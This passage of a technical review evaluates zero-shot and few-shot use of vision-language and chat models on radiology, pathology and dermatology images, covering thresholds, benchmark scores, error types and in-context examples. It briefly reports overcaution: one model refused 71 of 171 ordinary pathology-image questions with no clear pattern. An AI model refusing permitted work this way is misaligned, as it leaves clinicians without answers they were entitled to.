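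Tong and colleagues measured how much the threshold matters. They compared BiomedCLIP with a small network of about 286,000 weights, which they trained on labelled images for each task. The tasks were pneumonia, on a public collection with 4,708 training images, and tuberculosis, on 662 X-rays from Shenzhen. They then chose new thresholds for BiomedCLIP that gave the best F1 on validation images. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

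F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The best thresholds were 7.6% for pneumonia and 2.0% for tuberculosis. The sensitivity and specificity in the table were calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Tong and colleagues report and the make-up of the test sets.

| Task and model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, BiomedCLIP at 50% | 64% | 97% | 76.6% | 0.775 | 0.923 |
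| Pneumonia, BiomedCLIP tuned | 89% | 79% | 85.4% | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Pneumonia, small network | 99% | 57% | 83.2% | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| Tuberculosis, BiomedCLIP at 50% | 32% | 100% | 65.3% | 0.481 | 0.857 |
| Tuberculosis, BiomedCLIP tuned | 72% | 84% | 77.9% | 0.768 | 0.857 |
| Tuberculosis, small network | 84% | 68% | 76.4% | 0.783 | 0.876 |

BiomedCLIP ranked the images fairly well, but it missed about two-thirds of the tuberculosis cases because they scored below the default threshold of 50%. It produced no false alarms. When similarities are multiplied by 100, a threshold of 2% means calling an image positive even if the sentences describing a normal image match it better by almost 0.04.

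Tong and colleagues conclude that the tuned BiomedCLIP beat the small network on pneumonia, with an F1 of 0.884 against 0.880. That conclusion is weak because they report a tuned threshold only for BiomedCLIP. The small network missed 4 of 390 pneumonia cases and raised 101 false alarms, while the tuned BiomedCLIP missed 43 cases and raised 48 false alarms, so the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The small network had a slightly higher AUROC on both tasks.

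The chosen thresholds are also unreliable. The one for tuberculosis rests on about 66 validation images and was the lowest value in the search range, so an even lower one might have scored better. F1 also depends on prevalence, and 62% of the pneumonia test images showed the disease, so the best F1 threshold would be different in a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia.

The tuned version is not zero-shot use as defined here. Its weights did not change, but its pneumonia threshold was set using 524 labelled images, many more than most few-shot methods use. A hospital has to label test cases anyway, so it would mainly need to label some more to set the threshold. The distinction matters more to readers of papers, because a "zero-shot" sensitivity or F1 usually depends on a threshold set with labels from the test hospital, while a zero-shot AUROC need not.

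### CheXzero on chest radiographs

Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on 377,110 chest X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public US collection, without labelling the images for disease. They started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP and used only each report's "impression", the radiologist's short summary.

They then tested the model on 500 X-rays from Stanford, for which a panel of radiologists had set the reference standard. The mean AUROC over five findings was 0.889, with individual values from 0.816 for atelectasis to 0.932 for pleural effusion. The best supervised model reached 0.931. Tiu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three other radiologists using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect calls and 0 for calls unrelated to the truth. CheXzero scored 0.523 and the radiologists averaged 0.530, a difference well within the margin of error.

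The result behind "expert-level" in the paper's title relied on labelled data. Tiu and colleagues used a labelled validation set, also from Stanford, to set a threshold for each finding and to pick the ten best snapshots of the model from training. They averaged the outputs of those ten snapshots. The best single snapshot scored 0.473, with a 95% interval of 0.434 to 0.510 that lies wholly below the radiologists' average. Tiu and colleagues list the repeated use of labelled validation data as a limitation.

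A model that ranks images well can also make unreliable positive calls. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.892 but an F1 of 0.333, or four errors (false positives and missed cases combined) for every true case found. The radiologists' F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.385.

### CT-CLIP on chest CT

Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, extended the method to whole CT volumes. They trained their model, CT-CLIP, on chest CT scans and reports from one hospital in Istanbul. The full dataset, CT-RATE, has 25,692 scans from 21,304 patients, of whom 1,304 were set aside for validation. Hamamci and colleagues tried seven pairs of sentences and kept the pair that scored best, "{Abnormality} is present" and "{Abnormality} is not present".

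CT-CLIP's mean AUROC over 18 findings was 0.731 on the Istanbul validation scans, 0.102 higher than CT-Net's, a supervised model that the team retrained on the same collection. CT-CLIP also beat CT-Net on two American collections, RAD-ChestCT and a private set from Pittsburgh. An independent team ran the Pittsburgh test without adapting the model. However, the thresholds at every site were based on a tenth of that site's labelled scans.

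The comparison does not show that labels are unnecessary, because CT-Net was a weak baseline. In the preprint of the same study, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024) report that CT-Net's AUROC in Pittsburgh was between 0.43 and 0.51 for all 18 findings, about what guessing would give. CT-CLIP's AUROC there was below 0.60 for 12 of the 18.

| CT-CLIP's zero-shot AUROC | Istanbul | RAD-ChestCT | Pittsburgh |
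|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Consolidation | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Emphysema | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Lung nodule | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Mean of all findings tested | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The average covers large differences between findings. The model ranks patients usefully for pleural effusion at all three sites but is close to useless for lung nodules at any of them. The small size of nodules probably matters more than the number of examples. Nodules are common in chest CT reports, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the reason. CT-CLIP divides each scan into 13,824 cubes with 15 mm sides, then condenses them all into a single list of 512 numbers. A nodule 5 mm across fills about 2% of one cube. Tiu and colleagues likewise expected CheXzero to need larger images to classify small abnormalities better.

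The reference standard in Istanbul and Pittsburgh is also imperfect, because an automatic classifier extracted the labels from radiology reports and treated any condition that a report did not mention as absent. Hamamci and colleagues state that detection is not yet good enough for clinical use.

Newer models achieve higher AUROCs than CT-CLIP on the same scans. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) reports gains of 7.4 points on the Istanbul scans and 4.8 on RAD-ChestCT. *EXACT* (2026) reports a zero-shot AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84 on the Istanbul scans, but it finds that the 2025 model leads CT-CLIP by only about one or two points on RAD-ChestCT.

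Poorly worded prompts can also make a model's image features look less informative than they are. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) used CT-CLIP's prompt pair with Pillar-0, another chest CT model, and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.682 on the Istanbul scans. They then ignored the text encoder and used 600 labelled scans to pick the ten most informative numbers in the image embedding for each finding. This raised the AUROC to 0.798 without changing the model. The gain on RAD-ChestCT was smaller, from 0.634 to 0.686. A low zero-shot result therefore does not prove that the encoder fails to capture a finding, and a few hundred labels may recover much of the loss.

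### Rare findings and findings nobody asked about

In principle, a matching model can look for anything a user can describe, and Hamamci and colleagues suggest that CT-CLIP could recognise a rare lung condition from a combination of familiar features. Their experiments don't test this, since all 18 findings came from the same kind of reports the model had learned from.

Tiu and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 39,053 radiologist-labeled X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. CheXzero reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 6 of 57 findings and at least 0.70 on 38. For pneumothorax it reached 0.766, compared with 0.873 for a supervised model. The test included only findings with more than 50 cases, so it didn't measure performance on rarer ones.

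Low scores on every prompt are not a reason to clear a patient, because the model scores only the findings named in the prompts. If no prompt mentions rib fractures, a patient whose only abnormality is a rib fracture gets low scores throughout and looks healthy. Adding a general prompt for a normal image helps little. On PadChest, CheXzero's AUROC for "no finding" was 0.755, compared with 0.871 for the supervised model.

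A clinician can reasonably use the model's ranking to decide which scans to read first if the finding is large, common in reports, and one the model has already been tested for on local patients. The display should hide each scan's percentage, because readers would take 95% for a probability of disease, when rewording the text prompt could change it to 62%.

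## Zero-shot reading and reporting with chat models

A chat model writes its own sentences, so it can report a rib fracture that no prompt mentioned, including one that isn't there.

### From pixels to sentences

The image encoder of a chat model cuts the image into small squares called patches, and the projector turns the numbers for each patch into a token, the unit a language model works with. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. If a program shrinks a chest radiograph 35 cm wide to 896 × 896 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, the image becomes 4,096 patches, each about 5.5 mm wide. Some models merge neighbouring patches to save computing power. Merging these into 256 tokens would leave one token for every 22 mm square, while a thin fracture line might be only a pixel or two wide.

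The language model receives the image tokens and the prompt and generates its answer in sequence, as Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*. For an image v, a prompt x and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | v, x) = P(w₁ | v, x) × P(w₂ | w₁, v, x) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, v, x)

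Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the text so far, but the image may contribute very little. After "no pleural effusion or", the next word in a chest report is very often "pneumothorax", whatever the radiograph shows. Early words also influence later ones. If the model writes "right" for a disease on the left, the sentences that follow will probably describe the right lung too, making the report internally consistent but wrong.

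Fluent text from a chat model is not evidence that the image supports what the text says. Even correct answers may depend little on the image. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 67% on Japanese radiology board questions without the images and 72% with them.

### Choosing the images, the history and the answer format

A CT study can contain hundreds of slices, so someone has to choose which ones the model receives. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They gave ten models, now old, 360 public teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness, and the grade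 received full weight for the first diagnosis and one-fifth for the last. The highest weighted grade was the case's score.

Adding key slices picked by a radiologist to the clinical history raised the average scores of all ten models, by 20% to 139%. On the routine cases, the eight models that could take every frame scored 5% to 31% lower with whole scans than with key slices. No model averaged more than 1.5 out of 3 under any condition.

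Key slices make the task easier, because a radiologist has already found the abnormality and discarded the slices without it. A hospital that wants the model to find disease should expect results closer to those for whole scans. Even the whole-scan results may be optimistic, since a radiologist chose the display settings to suit each patient's disease. But the models received the whole scans as compressed video, which may account for part of the drop from the key-slice results.

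The main display setting for CT is the window. A scanner records density in Hounsfield units (HU) over a range of several thousand, while an ordinary image file has 256 shades of grey. A window with centre L and width W spreads those shades over part of the range:

grey level = 255 × (HU − (L − W/2)) / W

A CT window is the range of densities shown as shades of grey. Everything below it becomes black and everything above it white. Fresh blood in the brain may be 30 Hounsfield units denser than the tissue around it. That is a difference of about 96 shades in a window 80 units wide, but only about four in a window 2,000 units wide, where the bleed could be almost invisible. A team should therefore send the model each region in the windows a radiologist would use. It should also check whether the vendor's software shrinks large images before the model receives them.

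A clinical history can change how a chat model reads an image. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues gave three general chat models a chest radiograph with innumerable lung metastases. From the image alone, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all diagnosed pneumonia or COVID-19. With the history, Gemini and Claude named metastases, while GPT-5.4 still described pneumonia. Including the history is realistic because radiologists get it too, but it may supply a diagnosis that the model failed to find on the image. Testing each case with and without the history separates what the model finds on the image from what the history adds.

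The answer format determines which errors can appear. A model choosing from a list of options cannot give a diagnosis that isn't on the list. A request for one diagnosis is easy to score but excludes a second finding. A free-text report allows unlisted diagnoses and multiple findings but is much harder to score. A fixed template makes omissions easier to notice but can lead the model to write "normal" under every heading.

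### RadLE v1

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) built a test from cases that experts tend to get right and novices tend to miss. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two board-certified radiologists selected 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 radiographs. Each case is one image with one unambiguous diagnosis and no clinical history. The team keeps the images private, and a reverse image search found no public copies.

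Five chat models answered every case three times through their public web pages, with reasoning switched on. The prompt required the single most specific diagnosis, without explanations or expressions of uncertainty. Blinded experts gave one point for an exact match, half a point for a partly correct answer and nothing otherwise. Four radiologists and four trainees read the same images.

In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test with Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They ran it once through a web page and three times through the programming interface (API) at a high reasoning setting.

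| Reader | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75% to 90% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, API | 57% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web page | 51% | Not reported |
| Trainees | 45% | 39% to 52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20% to 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19% to 39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14% to 33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6% to 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0% to 3% |

The gap between radiologists and models is too large to be due to chance. The claim that Gemini outperformed the trainees is less certain, because the trainees' score is in doubt. The original paper also lists their scores by type of scan as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, which average 56%, not the reported 45%. If 56% is right, Gemini's web result was below the trainees' and its API result was level with theirs.

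Gemini's lead over GPT-5 also depends on the test. On 679 difficult radiology cases in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 was right 30.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 21.5%.

The larger test also gave a different result for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text many chat models generate before answering. On RadLE, GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average wait rose from 10 to 66 seconds. On the 679 cases, its score rose from 24.0% at minimal effort to 30.9% at medium. The results are compatible because RadLE's 50 cases are too few to detect a gain of a few points, and "minimal" is a lower setting than "low". A team can use its development set to check whether more effort helps on its own task.

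Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning text, sorted the errors into three main groups (perceptual, interpretive and communication) and described four patterns that resemble human cognitive biases. All the examples come from GPT-5.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Perceptual: missed finding | Missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower ureter into the bladder |
| Perceptual: invented finding | Reported cysts in normal kidneys on the same image and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
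| Perceptual: wrong location | Found a cyst in the central chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Interpretive: wrong meaning | Noted a raised collarbone, then diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separated joint above it |
| Interpretive: stopped too early | Diagnosed nerve damage in the pons, part of the brainstem, and missed Joubert syndrome, a malformation |
| Communication: conclusion contradicts findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the radiograph normal |
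| Anchoring on a first idea | Noted signs of an underdeveloped thigh bone but returned to its first diagnosis, hip dysplasia |
| Preference for common diagnoses | Diagnosed pneumonia or a lung clot in patients with rare malformations of the lung vessels |
| Neglected region | Described an artefact in the spleen and missed a shrunken liver and swollen veins in the oesophagus |
| Effect of the prompt | Identified two abnormal joins between foot bones but named one, probably because the prompt asked for one diagnosis |

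The classes are useful as a checklist for reviewing reports, but the paper gives examples without counts, so readers can't tell which errors are most common. The explanations are also tentative, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer, and nobody tested whether the preference for common diagnoses comes from their frequency in the training data.

Deliberately hard cases can show that a model is unreliable on unusual disease, and they leave room to measure progress, but they do not give its error rate in routine work. Every RadLE case has a diagnosis to find, so the test cannot measure false alarms on normal scans, which make up much of a routine list. A single chosen image also does not test whether a model can search a whole study.

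Chat models should score higher on easier cases, but routine cases are not always easier for them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* reported that an older AI tool, not a chat model, correctly read 91% of the films that nearly all radiologists got right and 50% of those that most got wrong. In the test by Wu, Wu and colleagues, however, o3 averaged 1.14 points on the public teaching cases and 0.79 on the hospital's routine ones. Translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores further, so the language does not explain the drop. The public scores may be higher because some of those cases were in the models' training data.

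### Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the simulated board exam

Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, built Harrison.Rad 1.5 for X-rays and mammograms. The company adapted a language model to radiology reports, trained an image encoder on about 6 million pairs of images and reports, and then trained the combined model on questions and answers about images. The encoder's training included descriptions that read alike but differ clinically, to teach it the distinctions that matter to a radiologist. A second version, 1.5+, can also use the company's other models.

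Mall and colleagues, who work for the company, tested both versions on mock papers for the fellowship exam of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, whose real papers are not public. In the current format, the model describes 25 abnormal X-rays for up to five marks each. The team estimated a pass mark for each paper, between 69 and 77 out of 125. In the older "rapid" format, about half of the 30 X-rays are normal, and a pass requires 27 correct answers.

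| Model | Average mark out of 125 | Current papers passed | Rapid papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 74.8 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 70 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 63.5 | 8 of 16 | 17 of 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B (first version) | 21.7 | 0 | 0 |

The company's claim that its model met the passing standard needs qualifying. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed only half of the current papers, and its average mark was below the average pass mark of 73. Both 1.5 and 1.5+ failed at least three-quarters of the rapid papers. Version 1.5+ did worse on these than 1.5, which the company attributes to detailed answers that lost marks on normal films.

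Harrison.ai also assembled the papers, had a language model mark the current ones, and chose the settings for its competitors. It switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, while its own model could use 300. These choices probably lowered the general models' scores, though nobody knows by how much. GPT-5.4 would still have struggled with a fairer set-up, since it earned 36% of the marks and the company's own radiologists would have set the pass mark at about 50%. The specialised model's lead is therefore credible, but the test doesn't show how large it would be under fairer conditions.

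Harrison.Rad 1.5's lead was much smaller when the question supplied the possible diagnoses. On more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, it picked the right diagnosis 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.4. So a high multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a model writes a report.

Outside evaluators have tested the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2025 challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, participants rated its drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. No regulator has cleared either Harrison model for clinical use.

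### Newer general models

Published tests of general models on radiology images lag behind model releases. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 45.8% of questions on VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about radiology images, and GPT-5 answered 33.5%. On a similar set, SLAKE, the four models tested scored between 38% and 49%, too close to rank. On RadLE 2.0, the new 200-case version of RadLE, all 16 models scored below the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

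Claude Fable 5 also refused 71 of 171 questions about pathology images, with no clear pattern in the content. Accuracy on the answered cases alone overstates how useful a model is, so a hospital needs to count refusals too and decide who handles those cases.

The closest evidence for the GPT-6 series comes from dermatology. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two photographs each of 200 biopsied skin lesions. Each model chose the correct diagnosis out of six for 42% of the lesions, while a small network trained for the task reached 62%. GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions in total, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. A clinician who sees one answer at a time cannot detect that the model overuses a diagnosis, but a table of its answers against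 the true diagnoses makes this obvious.

These results don't carry over directly to radiology, and the lesions were harder to assess than average because a doctor had chosen to biopsy every one. They still show that a chat model with strong general ability in 2026 may not read medical images accurately.

### What errors look like in a report

Invented findings can be as specific as real ones. In an example from Mall and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 described central venous catheters on both sides of a chest that contained none. Gemini 3 Flash reported enlarged lymph nodes in a patient with heart failure and diagnosed sarcoidosis. The company selected these examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. It also cites a study with readers at three hospital centres, in which the rate of invented findings was 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 53.8% for MedRAX, an agentic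 system.

A chat model can identify a disease correctly but report it on the wrong side. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, placed a left upper lung mass on the right. On the company's multiple-choice questions about side, GPT-5.4 was correct 88.2% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 50.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A reader can't detect this error from the rest of the sentence, and so has to compare the stated side with the image.

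Missed second findings are harder to notice, because the report already contains a plausible explanation for the patient's symptoms. On the radiograph with lung metastases, Gemini and Claude named the metastases once they had the history, but only the Harrison model also reported the patient's central line. Reading the image before the report is safer, because a reader who only checks each sentence against the image can find them all true and still miss what the report leaves out.

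Invented comparisons with earlier scans come from the reports used in training. Radiologists usually have earlier scans, so their reports contain words such as "unchanged", "improved" and "increasing". A model trained with only the current image learns to produce these words without the evidence for them. A doctor who reads that a nodule is "stable" might cancel a follow-up scan. If the model received no earlier image, any such word is unsupported, and a simple text search can flag it. The reader still needs to check any reported change on both images when the model did receive an earlier one.

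### Different answers to the same image

A chat model usually picks each token at random according to computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. At a temperature of 1, two runs will produce the same side only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the more likely word, so it writes "left" every time. This makes the answer repeatable but no more likely to be correct, and the reader can no longer tell from repeated runs that the two probabilities were close. Some hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.7, ignore the setting.

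On RadLE, Datta and colleagues measured agreement between runs with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, o3 0.61, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53 and Grok-4 0.41. Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa of about 0, which Datta and colleagues call poor reproducibility, but its runs agreed closely because nearly all its answers were wrong every time. Kappa cannot measure reliability when nearly every score is the same.

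The kappas also measure agreement between scores, not between diagnoses. If GPT-5 answered "Crohn disease" on one run and "intussusception" on the next for a patient with appendicitis, both answers would score 0 and count as agreement. The diagnoses may therefore have varied more than the scores did.

Gemini 3.0 Pro's three API runs scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, a spread of eight percentage points. Datta and colleagues call this stable, which is fair for the average but not for individual patients, since similar totals can come from different sets of correct answers. A team should run its test set several times and count how many cases change from right to wrong. If it plans to combine runs in practice, it should score the combination too. It also needs to repeat the test when the vendor updates a hosted model, because the same prompt and image may then produce a different report.

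## Few-shot use with a handful of labelled cases

Few-shot use covers two very different procedures. A user can put labelled cases into a chat model's prompt, and the model processes them again with every new image. Or a developer can use the cases once to train a small add-on for a frozen model. A paper that reports "ten-shot" accuracy may mean either, and its count of ten often excludes most of the labels the method needed.

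### Labelled cases in the prompt

A prompt with in-context examples usually contains an instruction, the allowed answers, the example images with their correct labels, and finally the new image. With ten examples in each of two classes, the model receives 21 images to classify one.

In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) describe testing few-shot prompting in late 2023 with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI chat model that accepted images. The tasks included telling two kinds of colon polyp apart and finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, using small squares cut from digitised tissue slides. Each prompt contained the same number of examples from each class.

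The examples were chosen either at random or by similarity to the new image. To measure similarity, a pathology model called Phikon turned every labelled image into an embedding. Within each class, the program selected the images whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the new image's. It skipped images from the same patient where the dataset identified patients.

| Examples per class | Polyps, random | Polyps, similar | Lymph nodes, random | Lymph nodes, similar |
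|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 88.3% |

On lymph node images, the gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Without examples, GPT-4V found every cancer but reported cancer in 80% of the normal images. With ten similar examples per class, that false alarm rate fell to 20%, and the overall accuracy implies that the model still found 29 of the 30 cancers. Better setting the threshold for reporting cancer could have had much the same effect.

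Each of these tests used only 60 images, so the 95% interval around the best polyp result runs from 73% to 92%. The similar examples also came from labelled collections of 3,152 polyp images and 327,680 lymph node images. Ferber and colleagues also classified polyps using only Phikon, the encoder that had selected the examples, by a vote among the nearest labelled images. This was about 10 points more accurate than GPT-4V's best result.

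Results on a wider range of medical images were less encouraging. For *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 11 medical experts wrote 111 problems covering 13 types of image. Each problem has a question about an image and at least two solved examples that the expert designed to demonstrate the task. Fifteen chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the questions with and without the examples.

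The examples raised the average score from 23.8% to 30.5% when a language model marked the free-text answers. (The paper reports an average gain of 8 points, but its listed scores give 6.7.) When clinicians marked the answers, the average rose less, from 24.4% to 28.6%. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the language model accepted some answers because they copied the wording of the examples. Even with the language model marking, seven of the 15 models being tested scored below 27.9%, the score a program would get by picking one of the examples' answers at random.

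These models are now old, but later results are also mixed. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain images, examples raised GPT-4o's average F1 across classes from 0.517 to 0.595, moving it slightly ahead of GPT-5 Chat, which had led without examples. However, examples appeared to make some other models' classifications less stable. A team that plans to use examples should therefore include them when it compares models.

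Evidence from chest radiographs is limited. In a pilot study, *The Effect of Structured Context on Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 28% to 62% when the prompt added both labelled examples and a step-by-step reading method, so the study can't show how much the examples contributed.

### Which examples, how many and in what order

Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* that the similarity of the examples to the image being classified matters more than the number of examples. They ran 11 open-weight models on a laptop, so patient photographs would not have to leave a clinic. The models sorted 250 wound photographs into ten classes with no examples, ten random examples, or the ten most similar examples from a labelled pool.

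| Model | No examples | Ten random | Ten similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8% | 65.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.0% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.0% | 32.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 12.8% | 19.6% | 32.8% |
| Vote among similar images, no chat model | – | – | 70.8% |

Random examples barely helped the best model, while examples similar to the test photograph added 22 points. The similar examples came from a pool of 1,219 labelled photographs, so "ten-shot" refers only to the number of examples in the prompt and understates the labelling work. The gain may also be partly artificial, because Martvel and colleagues split photographs between the pool and the test set at random. One picture of a wound could be in the pool and another in the test set, and a similarity search would match them.

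The most similar images may be near-copies of one another and add little. One remedy is to choose examples one at a time by

0.7 × similarity to the new image − 0.3 × highest similarity to an example already chosen

This rule made little difference, raising the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 27B from 86.0% to 87.2% and lowering Gemma's from 86.8% to 86.4%. *MedICL* (2026) instead selects examples by scan type, body part and question type, and checks that the model can answer each example itself.

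More examples soon stop helping. In the wound tests, average accuracy rose by about 1.2 points for every two similar images added between two and ten, and by only 0.1 points after that. Responses also kept getting slower, with Qwen 3.5 27B taking 25 seconds per photograph with ten examples and 44 seconds with twenty. Rabow and colleagues report that accuracy sometimes fell as the number of examples rose, but their longer prompts were for different problems, which may have been harder.

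The order of the examples can greatly affect a model's answers. For 69 of the SMMILE problems, at least one example had the same answer as the new case. Moving such an example to the end raised one model's score by as much as 71 percentage points, and moving it to the start lowered scores by up to 47 points. A clinic can't use this to improve accuracy, because nobody knows the correct answer for a new patient in advance. If the last example shows a pneumothorax, the model may be more likely to report one in the new patient. A team can estimate the effect of order by running its development cases with the same examples in several orders and counting how many answers change.

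If 2% of patients have a disease, ten cases drawn at random will include no example of it 82% of the time, so a team normally has to choose positive cases deliberately. But a prompt in which half the examples are positive could encourage the model to overcall the disease, so the team should check the model's specificity. Selecting examples by similarity can also leave the classes unbalanced. Ferber and colleagues took equal numbers from each class, but Martvel and colleagues took the most similar images whatever their labels, so all ten could show the same diagnosis.

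### Does the model learn from the example images?

Examples can raise a score without teaching the model anything about images. They show the expected wording, the possible answers and which answer is common. Rabow and colleagues gave a language model only the text of the SMMILE problems. Adding the examples' questions and answers raised its score from 5.3% to 16.5%, a larger gain than the average for vision-language models given the images.

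When the examples resemble the new case, a model can also do well by copying their labels, so the wound study included a simple vote among those labels for comparison. Qwen 3.5 27B was right on 96% of the photographs that the vote got right and on 62% of those the vote got wrong, which suggests it did more than copy. The 2-billion-parameter version did no better than the vote, and the smallest models did so much worse that a clinic would get better results from the vote alone.

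Even the 27-billion-parameter version gave a label from its ten examples 98% of the time. If none of those examples shows the right diagnosis, the model will probably miss it.

The best evidence that models can use the example images comes from outside medicine. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict common knowledge, such as by giving a peacock three legs. Without examples, models often answered "two". Sixteen examples with balanced answers raised the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model by 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The larger gain on edited pictures suggests that the model learned more than the answer format, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

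Shuffling the examples' labels barely affected small models in the same experiments. Examples also did not reliably help models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a skill they lacked. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *TwinICL* that six open-weight models consistently learned less from image examples than from text versions of the same 38 tasks.

If these findings carry over to radiology, examples could help a chat model that detects an unusual sign but defaults to a common diagnosis, but they would do little for one that can't resolve a thin fracture line. A team can check its model by shuffling the labels among the examples and rerunning the development set. If accuracy hardly changes, the model isn't learning from the examples which images go with which labels.

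### Training a small add-on

To train a linear probe, a developer fits a list of weights w, one for each number in the image embedding v, and a constant b. The probe's score for a new image is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

If the embedding has 512 numbers, the probe has 512 weights and one constant, or 513 parameters. Suppose the developer has 32 images, 16 with the disease and 16 without. Requiring a particular score for each image gives 32 equations for 513 unknowns, so many different sets of parameters can fit. The probe can therefore almost always separate the 32 images perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training images is no evidence that it has learned the disease.

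Since the images can't determine the weights, something else has to. The usual answer is regularisation, which adds a penalty for moving the weights away from a chosen starting point w₀:

loss = average error on the labelled images + (λ/2) |w − w₀|²

Ordinary regularisation pulls the probe's weights towards zero. With a matching model, the text encoder provides a better target, because the earlier zero-shot classifier is a linear probe with w₀ = α(t₊ − t₋) and b = 0, where t₊ and t₋ are the embeddings of the positive and negative sentences. A very large λ keeps the probe at the zero-shot answer, while a very small λ lets it fit chance patterns in the 32 images, such as a side marker that appears mostly on the positive ones.

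Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues replaced the training with a formula. For each class c, with N labelled images in total,

w_c = t_c + (1 / (λNτ)) × (sum of the embeddings of the labelled images in class c)

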